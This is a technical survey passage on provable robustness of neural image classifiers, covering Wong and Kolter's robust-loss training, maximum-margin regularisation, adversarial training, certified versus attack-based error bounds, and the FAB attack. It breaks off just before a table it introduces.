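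Better slopes can't remove the slack in the triangle itself. For the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), at the same point and with the same ε = 0.4, the true minimum is still 0.2, but the second unit now has a negative coefficient. The bound therefore has to use the upper edge of the triangle, whose slope is fixed, and the last term of J subtracts 0.3 × 0.8125, or about 0.244. The resulting bound is 0.05, and a solver would also get 0.05.

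Bounding the original margin under other norms requires only a change of dual norm. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.4, the input to the second unit ranges from about −0.07 to 1.07 and the bound is about 0.194. With an ℓ1 radius of 0.4, both units are stable and the bound is exactly 0.2. The true minimum is 0.2 in both cases. In large networks the ℓ2 bound can be much looser. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) offers one way to tighten it, which starts from a linear bound that holds on the whole box around an ℓ2 ball, then tightens the constant, since the bound needs to hold only on the ball. With 784 pixels, the corners of that box are 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the improvement can be large.

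### From the bound to a training loss

In the cross-entropy loss, Wong and Kolter replace every score difference f_s − f_y with −J_s, where J_s is the lower bound on the margin over the wrong class s. The robust loss is therefore

log(1 + Σ exp(−J_s)).

No permitted perturbation can raise f_s − f_y above −J_s, so none can raise the ordinary loss above the robust loss. In the first example worked by hand, at ε = 0.4, the ordinary loss is about 0.313 on the unperturbed point and 0.598 at the true worst point, while the robust loss is 0.641. With more than two classes, the bound can also be loose because the formula takes the worst perturbation for each wrong class separately, whereas an attacker must choose one perturbation for all of them.

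Every step of the calculation is differentiable, including the intervals [ℓ, u], so ordinary gradient descent can minimise the robust loss. Some MNIST runs failed to converge from a random start at radius 0.1. Wong and Kolter got them to converge by starting with a radius of 0.05 and raising it steadily over the first 50 of 100 epochs.

The training also makes the network easier to certify. The term ε‖a‖₁ penalises the weights, and in the trained MNIST network many weights, and some entire filters, are zero. Few units remain unstable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports an average of 121 unstable units per image among the 4,804 ReLUs of a network trained this way. Since stable units add no slack to the bound, training that minimises the bound also tends to make it more accurate.

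The bound can also help detect attacks on new images, whose correct labels are unknown. The user computes J for the class that the network predicts. If every J_s is positive, the image cannot be an altered version, within the radius, of one that the network would have classified differently. Otherwise, the system flags the image. This flags some unaltered images, but it also flags every image where an alteration within the radius changed the predicted class.

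### What the first version achieved

Wong and Kolter tested the method under ℓ∞ perturbations on three image datasets and one set of smartphone sensor readings used to recognise what the wearer is doing. SVHN, one of the image datasets, consists of photographs of house numbers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified bound |
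|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust loss | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 9.36 | 81.85 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust loss | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | standard | 16.01 | 83.43 | 100 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust loss | 20.38 | 33.74 | 40.67 |
| Activity recognition | 0.05 | standard | 4.95 | 63.82 | 81.56 |
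| Activity recognition | 0.05 | robust loss | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for SVHN. Its table has the figures above, but its text gives a certified bound of 42.09 per cent and an error of 34.52 per cent under PGD. In both cases, the certified bound is about seven points higher than the PGD error.

Robust-loss training clearly worked best on MNIST. The best earlier certified bound at this radius was 35 per cent, from a method by Raghunathan and colleagues that worked only for two-layer networks. The guarantee came with a much larger loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, where clean error more than doubled. The training curves there showed no overfitting, and Wong and Kolter suspected that the network was too small for the task.

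On activity recognition, where the network had a single hidden layer of 500 units, the certified bound on error was close to the error under attack. The bound stayed tight at larger training radii, but the networks became useless. At radius 0.25, clean error was 47.66 per cent and the certified bound was 64.47 per cent. At radius 1, clean error, error under FGSM and the certified bound were all 81.80 per cent, as one would expect from a network that gives every input the same label. No perturbation can change such a network's predictions, but it has learned nothing, so the certified bound has to be read together with the clean error.

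### How much the proof overstates the danger

Tjeng and colleagues measured the slack with a complete verifier. The verifier also uses the triangle relaxation, but it adds an on–off variable for each unstable unit and searches through the combinations. For the MNIST network trained at radius 0.1, they determined whether each test image had an adversarial example and found a true robust error of 4.38 per cent. (They give the network's clean error as 1.89 per cent, slightly above the original 1.80.) PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples on 0.27 per cent of the test images, and Wong and Kolter's bound had failed to certify another 1.44 per cent that were robust.

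The slack grows with the radius. For networks of the same design trained at larger radii, the figures were as follows.

| Radius | Clean error (%) | Error under PGD (%) | True robust error (%) | Wong and Kolter's bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 |

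PGD gets worse as well. At radius 0.4 it missed nearly ten points of real vulnerability, and the proof overshot by more than thirteen.

Salman and colleagues measured how much of the bound's slack came from the triangles and how much from the dual shortcut. They trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on the robust loss, then solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the intervals. At radius 0.1 the fast bound was 18.32 per cent, the exact linear program gave 17.24 and the true robust error was 14.45, so most of the slack came from the triangles. At radius 0.3 the figures were 66.85, 60.17 and 59.85 per cent, so nearly all of it came from the shortcut. The network trained for radius 0.3 already misclassified 39 per cent of clean images, so a better bound would hardly have made it useful. The paper's experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, which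 rules out training with exact linear programs.

### Cost, and the way to larger networks

Even with the shortcut, the MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics card. Wong and Kolter estimate that the method takes two to three orders of magnitude more computation than standard training, mostly to calculate the intervals. To compute ‖a‖₁ for every unit in a layer, the algorithm sends one vector through the network for each input pixel, plus another for each unstable unit in the earlier layers. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of units.

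Memory was also a problem. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) describes an attempt to track the safety of an MNIST network of the same design during robust-loss training. At radius 0.1, the certificates were too large to compute until epoch 32, and at 0.2 and 0.3 they remained too large throughout training. This is consistent with the computation depending on the number of unstable units, which is higher at larger radii and before robust-loss training has reduced it.

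*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) removed the quadratic cost by estimating ‖a‖₁ instead of computing it. The estimate uses random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If each entry of a is multiplied by an independent standard Cauchy number, the sum of the products behaves like a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by ‖a‖₁. Half of all standard Cauchy numbers lie between −1 and 1, so the median absolute value of several such sums estimates ‖a‖₁. The algorithm can then send 50 random vectors through the network instead of one per pixel, and a similar method handles the unstable units.

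An estimate can fall below the true value, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The certificates remain valid because the exact bound can be computed at test time, when the computer no longer has to store gradients. On the original MNIST network, the certified bound was only slightly worse, at 4.99 per cent when training with 50 random vectors compared with 4.48 per cent for exact training. With ten vectors the results were comparable, an epoch took less than a minute, and the computation fitted into 700 megabytes.

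The follow-up also derived a separate dual for each type of layer, and a program can combine these duals automatically for almost any architecture. This allowed the method to be used on residual networks, the largest one tested having 107,496 hidden units. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds for the small network, 466 for a larger convolutional one and 1,685 for the residual network. At that rate, 60 epochs on the residual network take about 28 hours.

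The table below gives the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, under ℓ∞ perturbations. The last two columns are for cascades, which are sequences of networks trained one after another.

| Network | Radius | Clean error | Certified bound | Clean error, cascade | Reported bound, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 38.91 | 52.75 | 39.35 | 39.35 |
| Large | 2/255 | 31.28 | 46.59 | 36.08 | 38.84 |
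| Residual | 2/255 | 31.72 | 46.11 | 35.93 | 36.41 |
| Small | 8/255 | 72.24 | 79.25 | 71.71 | 71.71 |
| Large | 8/255 | 80.56 | 83.43 | 79.14 | 79.24 |
| Residual | 8/255 | 71.33 | 78.22 | 70.77 | 70.95 |

A single network achieved a certified error bound of 46.11 per cent at 2/255, a large improvement on the previous best of 80 per cent. The residual network has 17 times as many hidden units as the small one, but its bound at 2/255 is only 6.6 points lower, and at 8/255 the large network did worse than the small one. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the penalty in the robust loss, which drives so many weights to zero that much of a large network goes unused. At 8/255 the best single network misclassified 71 per cent of unmodified images.

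For ℓ2 perturbations, they replaced the dual norm and used normal random numbers instead of Cauchy ones. They chose radii of 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10, so that the ℓ2 ball has roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball. (Their conversion formula gives 36/255 for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, but would give about 63/255 for its 3,072 colour values.) The best single networks had certified error bounds of 55.47 per cent on MNIST and 48.04 per cent on CIFAR-10, with clean errors of 11.88 and 38.80 per cent. The MNIST radius is very demanding because it is almost half the smallest distance between any two digits in the dataset.

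Cascades of networks produced the lowest bounds on robust error in the paper. After training one network, Wong and colleagues removed the training images that it could certify, trained a second network on the rest, and so on. A new image goes through the networks in order and takes its label from the first one that can certify its own prediction. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, cascading lowered the residual network's bound from 46.11 to 36.41 per cent but raised its clean error from 31.72 to 35.93 per cent.

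These cascade figures are not certified bounds in the sense used for single networks, because an attacker can also change which network decides. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, the radius is 1, and an image at 0 has correct class B. The first network predicts B below −0.5 and A above it, so it cannot certify the image. The second network predicts B everywhere and certifies the image, so the cascade counts it as proved. If an attacker moves the image to 0.9, it is 1.4 from the first network's boundary, so that network certifies A and the cascade gives the wrong label. Each certificate is valid for its own network, but together they do not prove that the cascade's answer stays the same. The single residual network's 46.11 per cent is therefore a valid upper bound on robust error, but the cascade's 36.41 per cent may not be.

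## How does maximum-margin regularisation work, alone and with adversarial training?

Robust-loss training bounds a network's outputs across the whole radius, but unstable ReLUs make that bound loose. Maximum-margin regularisation (MMR) starts from the linear region around each image, where the network is affine, so the hyperplane formula applies and no bound is needed. After standard training, these regions are usually too small to be useful. MMR both enlarges the regions around the training images and pushes the decision boundary away from those images.

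### The affine function around an image

Let S be the diagonal matrix that records the on–off pattern of one layer at an image x, with 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. Within the linear region of x, applying the ReLUs of that layer is the same as multiplying by S. The inputs to each layer's units are therefore an affine function Vz + a of the image z. In the first layer, V and a are simply the layer's weights and constants. If the next layer has weights W and constants b, its own V′ and a′ are

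V′ = W S V, a′ = W S a + b.

Croce and colleagues point out that one forward pass is enough to compute these for every layer. Those for the last layer give the class scores.

The hidden units also determine where the region ends. We number them from 1 to N and write v_j·z + a_j for the input to unit j. Unit j switches at the hyperplane where this input is zero, and the region consists of all points on the same side of every hyperplane as x. A first-layer unit's hyperplane is the same wherever x lies, but a deeper unit's hyperplane changes from region to region because it depends on which earlier units are on.

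### Two distances and a guarantee

The hyperplane formula gives the distance from x to the border of its region,

d_B(x) = min |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q, with the minimum over all hidden units j,

where ℓq is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. For a correctly classified image, it also gives the distance at which the affine function would change its decision,

d_D(x) = min (f_y(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖u_y − u_s‖_q, with the minimum over all wrong classes s,

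where u_s contains the weights of class s's score within the region.

Within distance d_B of x, no unit switches, so the network and the affine function have the same scores. The affine function has its first tie at distance d_D. This leaves two cases:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, the network has the same tie at distance d_D and none closer. The smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary therefore has size exactly d_D.
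- If d_B < d_D, the decision stays the same throughout the ball of radius d_B, so d_B is a safe radius. The true distance may be larger, because a different affine function applies beyond the border.

The two-input network from the first section falls into the second case under ℓ∞. At the point (1, 0.5), the first unit's input is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, so its hyperplane is 1.5/2 = 0.75 away. The second unit's input is x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, so its hyperplane is closer, and d_B = 0.5/2 = 0.25. With both units on, the margin is 2x₁ − 1, which gives d_D = 1/2 = 0.5. The theorem guarantees only 0.25, although the true distance is 0.5 and Wong and Kolter's method certifies about 0.445. Under ℓ1, the divisor is the largest absolute weight instead of the sum of absolute weights, so d_B and d_D are both 0.5 and the theorem gives the exact distance.

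Croce and colleagues improve the guarantee by also checking neighbouring regions. They flip the unit whose hyperplane is nearest, compute the affine function on the other side, and repeat this for up to five regions. In the ℓ∞ example one step is enough. Beyond the line x₁ = x₂ the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the nearest tie in that region is at (0.5, 0.5), again 0.5 away. The next border is 0.75 away, so the distance to the nearest tie is exactly 0.5.

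They also take into account that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which lengthened the guaranteed distances by 20 per cent on average.

### From the distances to a penalty

MMR turns the two distances into a penalty with two target distances, γ_B and γ_D:

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D).

Each term is zero once the distance reaches its target. Training minimises the average of the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the penalty. At (1, 0.5), with both targets at 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm, the border term is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the decision term is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, so the penalty is 0.5.

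One gradient step on this penalty alone, with λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and the output layer held fixed, changes the second unit from ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to ReLU(1.075x₁ − 0.925x₂ + 0.1). The distance from the input to the unit's hyperplane grows from 0.25 to about 0.356. The distance to the decision boundary also grows, from 0.5 to about 0.564, although its term in the penalty was zero.

The step also makes Wong and Kolter's certificate tighter. At radius 0.4, their lower bound on the margin was 0.106 before the step, and the true worst margin was 0.2. After the step, the bound is about 0.317 and the true worst margin about 0.353, so the gap shrinks from 0.094 to 0.036. The second unit is still unstable at this radius, but its input now ranges from about −0.09 to 1.51 instead of −0.3 to 1.3, so the triangle that encloses its output is much thinner.

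MMR makes d_D negative for training images that the network misclassifies. Suppose the point (0.4, 0.2) belongs to the same class as (1, 0.5). Its margin is −0.2, so it lies 0.1 from the boundary on the wrong side. If the penalty used the unsigned distance of 0.1, training would increase that distance and leave the point further on the wrong side. With d_D = −0.1, the decision term is 1.2, and lowering it brings the point closer to the correct side.

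When the decision boundary lies beyond the region border, d_D is only an estimate, because the network may switch to another affine function before the two class scores are equal. Croce and colleagues still consider it a useful proxy. The denominator of d_D, ‖u_y − u_s‖_q, measures how fast the difference between the two scores can change near x, and the penalty favours networks where this rate is low compared with the margin.

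The idea of controlling this rate goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko's *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). They derived a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a decision and trained networks with a matching penalty, called cross-Lipschitz regularisation. Croce and colleagues tested this penalty on a one-layer MNIST network under ℓ2 perturbations and obtained a certified bound on robust error of 7.2 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for AT and 6.4 per cent for MMR+AT.

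A forerunner of the decision term appears in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), where Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues proposed a loss that enforces a large margin at the input, hidden layers or output. With this loss, each training step on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, took about 1.6 times as much computation. Neither forerunner has a term for the border of the linear region.

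### Many hyperplanes at once

With thousands of hyperplanes around each image, moving only the nearest one per update would be slow. In practice, Croce and colleagues sum the penalty over the k_B nearest region borders and the k_D nearest decision hyperplanes:

Σ max(0, 1 − d_Bⁱ/γ_B) + Σ max(0, 1 − d_Dⁱ/γ_D),

where d_Bⁱ is the distance to the i-th nearest border hyperplane, d_Dⁱ is the corresponding signed distance for the decision hyperplanes, and the two sums run up to k_B and k_D. Croce and Hein divide each sum by its k. They give two reasons for including more than the nearest hyperplane: the region grows faster, and the neighbouring regions change as well, which helps a verifier that has to look beyond the first border.

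Moving many hyperplanes away from an input also makes more ReLUs stable. A first-layer unit is stable within radius ε exactly when its hyperplane is more than ε away, since both conditions amount to |w·x + b| > ε‖w‖_q. In deeper layers the two conditions are only nearly equivalent, because a hyperplane can shift when an earlier unit switches. The penalty therefore directly reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, which make Wong and Kolter's bound loose and a complete verifier slow.

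During training, k_B falls linearly from 10 to 2 per cent of the hidden units, or from about 480 hyperplanes to 96 for the MNIST version of the CNN. The paper's main text describes k_D as shrinking too, but the appendix on the experiments sets it to the number of classes throughout. The weight λ rises from a tenth of its final value to the full value over the first ten of 100 epochs. Croce and colleagues adopted the schedules for k_B and λ because they made training more stable. They chose λ and the target distances γ_B and γ_D by grid search for each dataset and network. The best values of γ_B and γ_D were equal and usually 1.5 to 2 times the test radius.

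### Adding adversarial training

MMR+AT keeps the penalty but trains on batches that are half ordinary images and half PGD images. Croce and colleagues also used this mixture for AT on its own, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on PGD images. PGD uses the test radius, with 40 steps on the two greyscale datasets and seven on the colour ones. For ℓ2 perturbations, it divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm instead of taking its sign. In the code that Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) released, one MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations has λ = 0.5 and both targets set to 0.2, twice the test radius.

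AT and MMR plausibly complement each other. PGD uses the real network across region borders, so it can reach points where the network fails even if the affine function around the original image doesn't reveal them. But AT is not designed to produce stable ReLUs, so the resulting network can be hard to certify. MMR's border term encourages stable ReLUs, but MMR only estimates where the decision boundary lies beyond the border.

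Like *MMR*, adversarial training (*AT*) moves the decision boundary. *MMA Training* (2018) argues that AT maximises either a lower or an upper bound on the margins, depending on how its fixed radius compares with them. It proposes choosing a separate radius for each training image, so that training maximises the margin itself.

Croce and colleagues state the reason for the border term, but the account of what AT adds is an interpretation, though their results are broadly consistent with it. Over 1,000 test images, they measured the average certified ℓ2 distance, which is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the average attack distance, which is an upper bound. On the Fashion-MNIST CNN, AT alone raised the attack distance from 0.32 to 0.80, but the certified distance only from 0.03 to 0.07. With MMR the figures were 0.88 and 0.17, and with MMR+AT they were 1.14 and 0.21.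 On CIFAR-10, however, adding AT to MMR raised the attack distance from 0.39 to 0.57 but lowered the certified distance from 0.16 to 0.13, so adding AT can reduce provable robustness.

### Testing the border term

Croce and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism indirectly, by training networks with the decision term but without the border term. They did not count the networks' unstable ReLUs, which would have measured the mechanism directly. The comparison covered two fully connected designs, each with 1,024 hidden units, arranged in one layer or in ten. All distances are average ℓ2 distances.

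| Dataset | Hidden layers | Clean error, full MMR (%) | Clean error, no border term (%) | Certified distance, full MMR | Certified distance, no border term | Attack distance, full MMR | Attack distance, no border term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 1.87 | 1.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| GTS | 1 | 11.15 | 12.09 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
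| GTS | 10 | 12.82 | 12.41 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 10.22 | 9.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 11.73 | 10.32 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

Removing the border term lowered the certified distance in every case. The drop was largest in the ten-layer networks, where the distance on GTS fell from 0.64 to 0.12. Attack distances rose in some cases and fell in others, so the border term mainly helps to prove robustness and does not reliably make attacks harder. This would be expected if the term works by making ReLUs stable.

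The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because on MNIST the networks without the border term had noticeably lower clean error, so weaker regularisation overall may account for part of the difference. On the ten-layer GTS network, however, the clean errors are close and the certified distances differ more than fivefold. The ablation did not include the CNN, which is the main network in the shared comparison.

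Pictures of the MNIST filters show that the MMR networks have many zero weights even in the second convolutional layer, unlike the other networks. Croce and colleagues suggest that this sparsity helps verifiers. On GTS and CIFAR-10, the filters after MMR+AT are less sparse and look more like those after AT. Croce and colleagues judged this by eye, whereas Tjeng and colleagues measured ReLU stability, though not for MMR. They found that a significant fraction of units were provably stable after each robust training method they examined. For a network trained on Wong and Kolter's loss at radius 0.1, the number of units that they could not prove stable rose abruptly beyond that radius.

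### How many distances become exact?

An image has an exact solution if the decision boundary is at least as close to it as the region border is. Larger regions make this more likely, and Croce and colleagues found that setting γ_D below γ_B increased the number of such images. The table gives the percentage of test images with an exact ℓ2 distance after MMR training.

| Dataset | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | CNN |
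|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GTS | 99.97 | 94.86 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.22 | 9.90 | 0.09 |

After standard training, the theorem solved at most 1.12 per cent of the test images, for the one-layer GTS network. With MMR, it solved nearly all of them for the one-layer GTS network, although the paper's table gives 99.97 per cent and the count in its text, 12,596 of 12,630, is 99.73 per cent. It solved almost none of the images for the CNNs, which Croce and colleagues attribute to the CNNs' lower robustness and to their structure, in which many units share the same weights.

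Where exact distances were available, they were 0.59 per cent longer than the bounds from Wong and Kolter's method on the one-layer GTS network and 6.53 per cent longer on the Fashion-MNIST one.

When the theorem gives only a lower bound, that bound is usually weaker than Wong and Kolter's. For the one-layer MNIST network, the average guaranteed distance was 0.22 using a single linear region, 0.29 using neighbouring regions as well, and 0.69 using Wong and Kolter's method. Croce and colleagues therefore used Wong and Kolter's method for their main evaluation, and MMR is better understood as a way to train networks that other methods can verify than as a way to verify them.

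Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, call MMR's own guarantees trivial in practice because the linear regions stay very small even in robust networks. They acknowledge that other verifiers can certify networks trained with MMR. The GTS results are a clear exception to this criticism, but they come from fully connected networks.

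Liu and colleagues also use distances to hyperplanes, but they don't confine the safe radius to the linear region. For a chosen radius ε, they compute a linear lower bound on each margin that holds throughout the ball, much as robust-loss training does. They then measure the distance d from the image to the nearest hyperplane where one of these bounds reaches zero. The smaller of ε and d is a safe radius. In the ℓ∞ example at ε = 0.45, Wong and Kolter's bound on the margin is about −0.011, so their test certifies nothing. That value comes from a linear bound of about 1.778x₁ + 0.222x₂ − 1, which equals 0.889 at (1, 0.5). Dividing 0.889 by the sum of the weights, 2, gives a safe radius of about 0.444, far more than the 0.25 from the linear region. Liu and colleagues' training penalty pushes these hyperplanes, rather than the region borders, away from the image. The method also works for networks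 with smooth activation functions, and they too combine it with adversarial training.

### Checking an attack against exact distances

Croce and colleagues used the GTS solutions to check the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that uses gradient-based optimisation to search for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the decision. They ran it on all 12,596 images whose exact distance they knew.

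The attack was accurate on most images, but its perturbation was at least 10 per cent longer than necessary on 2,330 images (18.5 per cent) and at least 20 per cent longer on 1,145 (about 9 per cent). The largest excess was 235 per cent. The attack therefore made these images seem much safer than they were. It also took 16,327 seconds, compared with 1,701 seconds for the exact method.

These figures come from one fully connected network that MMR had made unusually easy to solve, so the error rates may differ for other networks. For larger networks, where exact distances are rarely available, only a better attack can expose such errors. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents one for ReLU networks that does not use gradient descent. Accuracy under this attack was similar to or significantly lower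 than accuracy under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

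## Which defence does best against the norm it was trained for?

No defence is best on every dataset. When Croce and colleagues trained and tested each network against the same norm, KW and MMR+AT shared the best certified bounds under ℓ∞, and KW had the best ones under ℓ2 on three of the four datasets. AT usually had the lowest attack bound, but the verifiers could prove little about its networks' robustness.

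Each result is a range, so comparing two defences takes a rule. Defence A is provably better than defence B, for a given norm, radius and set of images, if A's certified bound lies below B's attack bound. In that case

true error of A ≤ certified bound of A < attack bound of B ≤ true error of B.

If the ranges overlap, the defences can't be ranked. Adversarial training can hardly rank above another defence under this rule, because that requires a low certified bound on its error. But it can easily avoid ranking below one, because that requires only a low attack bound.

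### Attacks and verifiers

For the attack bound, Croce and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of three methods found an adversarial example. The first was PGD with 40 steps. The second was the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which returns an adversarial example whenever it shows that an image is unsafe. The third was a gradient-free attack that Croce and colleagues published the same year. It starts from a perturbed image that the network already misclassifies, picks random points nearby, and solves for the closest misclassified point within each point's linear region.

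For the certified bound, an image counted as safe if either Wong and Kolter's bound or the complete verifier proved it safe. The verifier had 120 seconds per image and almost always ran out of time under ℓ2, so the ℓ2 certificates all come from Wong and Kolter's bound. The ℓ∞ bounds again cover 1,000 images, and the ℓ2 bounds cover the full test sets.

### Results under ℓ∞

Each cell gives the CNN's clean error, attack bound and certified bound, in per cent. The radius stands next to the dataset.

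| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | GTS, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91 / 74.0 / 100 | 9.50 / 96.0 / 100 | 7.11 / 63.0 / 99.5 | 24.63 / 91.0 / 100 |
| AT | 0.82 / 3.0 / 100 | 11.54 / 21.5 / 73.0 | 6.84 / 29.5 / 81.0 | 27.04 / 52.5 / 88.5 |
| KW | 1.26 / 4.4 / 4.4 | 21.73 / 32.4 / 32.4 | 15.56 / 36.1 / 36.6 | 38.91 / 46.6 / 48.0 |
| MMR | 1.65 / 6.0 / 6.0 | 14.52 / 33.2 / 33.6 | 13.31 / 49.5 / 49.6 | 34.61 / 57.5 / 61.0 |
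| MMR+AT | 1.19 / 3.6 / 3.6 | 14.50 / 26.6 / 30.7 | 14.88 / 38.3 / 38.4 | 35.38 / 47.9 / 54.2 |

KW, MMR and MMR+AT are provably better than standard training on all four datasets, by at least 13 points. AT is also provably better than standard training on Fashion-MNIST and, narrowly, on CIFAR-10.

KW is provably better than AT on CIFAR-10, where certification shows that its robust error is at most 48.0 per cent and attacks show that AT's is at least 52.5 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, it is unknown which is better, because KW's robust error is exactly 32.4 per cent but AT's could be anywhere from 21.5 to 73.0 per cent. KW misclassifies about as many unmodified Fashion-MNIST images as AT does under attack.

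MMR alone is provably worse than both KW and MMR+AT on every dataset. MMR+AT does better than KW on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and KW does better on GTS. On CIFAR-10, KW's certified bound is a tenth of a point above MMR+AT's attack bound. This one-image difference leaves open which of the two is better.

The ranking also depends on the architecture. Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison on a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, for every dataset except CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the order of KW and MMR+AT reversed, with a robust error of 10.9 per cent for KW and at least 14.0 per cent for MMR+AT. On GTS, KW's certified upper bound of 33.0 per cent was below AT's attack-based lower bound of 34.5 per cent, so KW provably had the lower robust error, which the CNN results don't prove.

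### Results under ℓ2

| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | GTS, 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.85 / 3.1 / 100 | 9.32 / 57.1 / 100 | 6.78 / 33.3 / 99.2 | 23.31 / 47.2 / 100 |
| AT | 0.87 / 1.8 / 100 | 8.10 / 20.4 / 100 | 8.75 / 23.8 / 98.6 | 25.82 / 35.8 / 100 |
| KW | 1.11 / 2.2 / 6.0 | 13.08 / 18.5 / 21.7 | 14.33 / 28.7 / 34.7 | 40.24 / 43.9 / 49.0 |
| MMR | 2.57 / 5.8 / 11.6 | 12.85 / 25.4 / 35.3 | 14.22 / 36.2 / 36.9 | 40.92 / 50.6 / 57.1 |
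| MMR+AT | 2.12 / 4.6 / 9.7 | 13.42 / 26.2 / 39.1 | 15.35 / 32.1 / 33.2 | 37.75 / 43.9 / 53.3 |

Comparing five training methods in pairs on four datasets gives 40 comparisons. The rule decides 26 of them under ℓ∞ but only nine under ℓ2, none of them on MNIST. At a radius of 0.3, the known attacks raise the standard network's error on MNIST to only 3.1 per cent, which leaves the defences little to improve on.

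Croce and colleagues write that MMR+AT provably beats standard training everywhere except on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under ℓ2. In their table, however, the exceptions are MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its margin on GTS is 0.1 points, or about 13 of 12,630 images.

On CIFAR-10, AT has by far the lowest attack bound, 35.8 per cent, but no useful certificate. KW has the lowest certified bound, 49.0 per cent, which is still higher than the attack bound of 47.2 per cent for standard training. KW's clean error of 40.24 per cent is also higher than AT's error under attack. KW could be the more robust of the two only if the attacks on the AT network missed adversarial examples for at least 8 per cent of the test images.

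That is possible but seems unlikely at such a small radius, where different attacks tend to give similar results. In the paper on the gradient-free attack, a larger MNIST network with ℓ2 adversarial training kept 93.0 per cent accuracy at radius 1 against one run of PGD, and 92.6 per cent against the strongest attack. At radius 2.5 the figures were 46.8 and 36.6 per cent.

### What more attacks changed

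A year later, Croce and Hein attacked the networks again. They increased PGD from 40 steps to 100, with ten restarts, and added FAB, the AutoAttack component that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. It comes from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Because it has no fixed radius, one run gives an attack bound for every radius. Each iteration has four steps:

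1. Treat the network as affine around the current point, and use the hyperplane formula to find the nearest decision hyperplane.
2. Project both the current point and the original image onto that hyperplane, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly. The original image's projection has a weight of at most 0.1, and less when the current point is already close to the hyperplane.
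4. If the network misclassifies the new point, record it if it is the closest so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original image.

The two-input network from the first section shows how FAB closes in on the boundary. At (1, 0.5) the margin is 2x₁ − 1, so the nearest hyperplane is x₁ = 0.5. With a 5 per cent overshoot, FAB lands on (0.475, 0.5), which the network misclassifies, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.525. It then moves a tenth of the way back to the starting point, reaching (0.5275, 0.5), which the network classifies correctly. The next iteration reaches x₁ ≈ 0.497, a misclassified point at a distance of about 0.503, compared with the true distance of 0.5.

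FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant doesn't affect it. Over 30 combinations of network and ℓ∞ radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 restarts for each attack, FAB was slightly stronger than PGD on average, reducing accuracy to 45.47 per cent compared with 46.07. In their worst cases, however, FAB left accuracy 17.1 points higher than the best attack did, and PGD left it 10.7 points higher. Running both is safer, as Croce and Hein argue for AutoAttack, because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images.

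The next table shows how the new attacks changed the results under ℓ∞. It leaves out standard training because the 2020 paper attacked a different set of standard networks. All figures are percentages.

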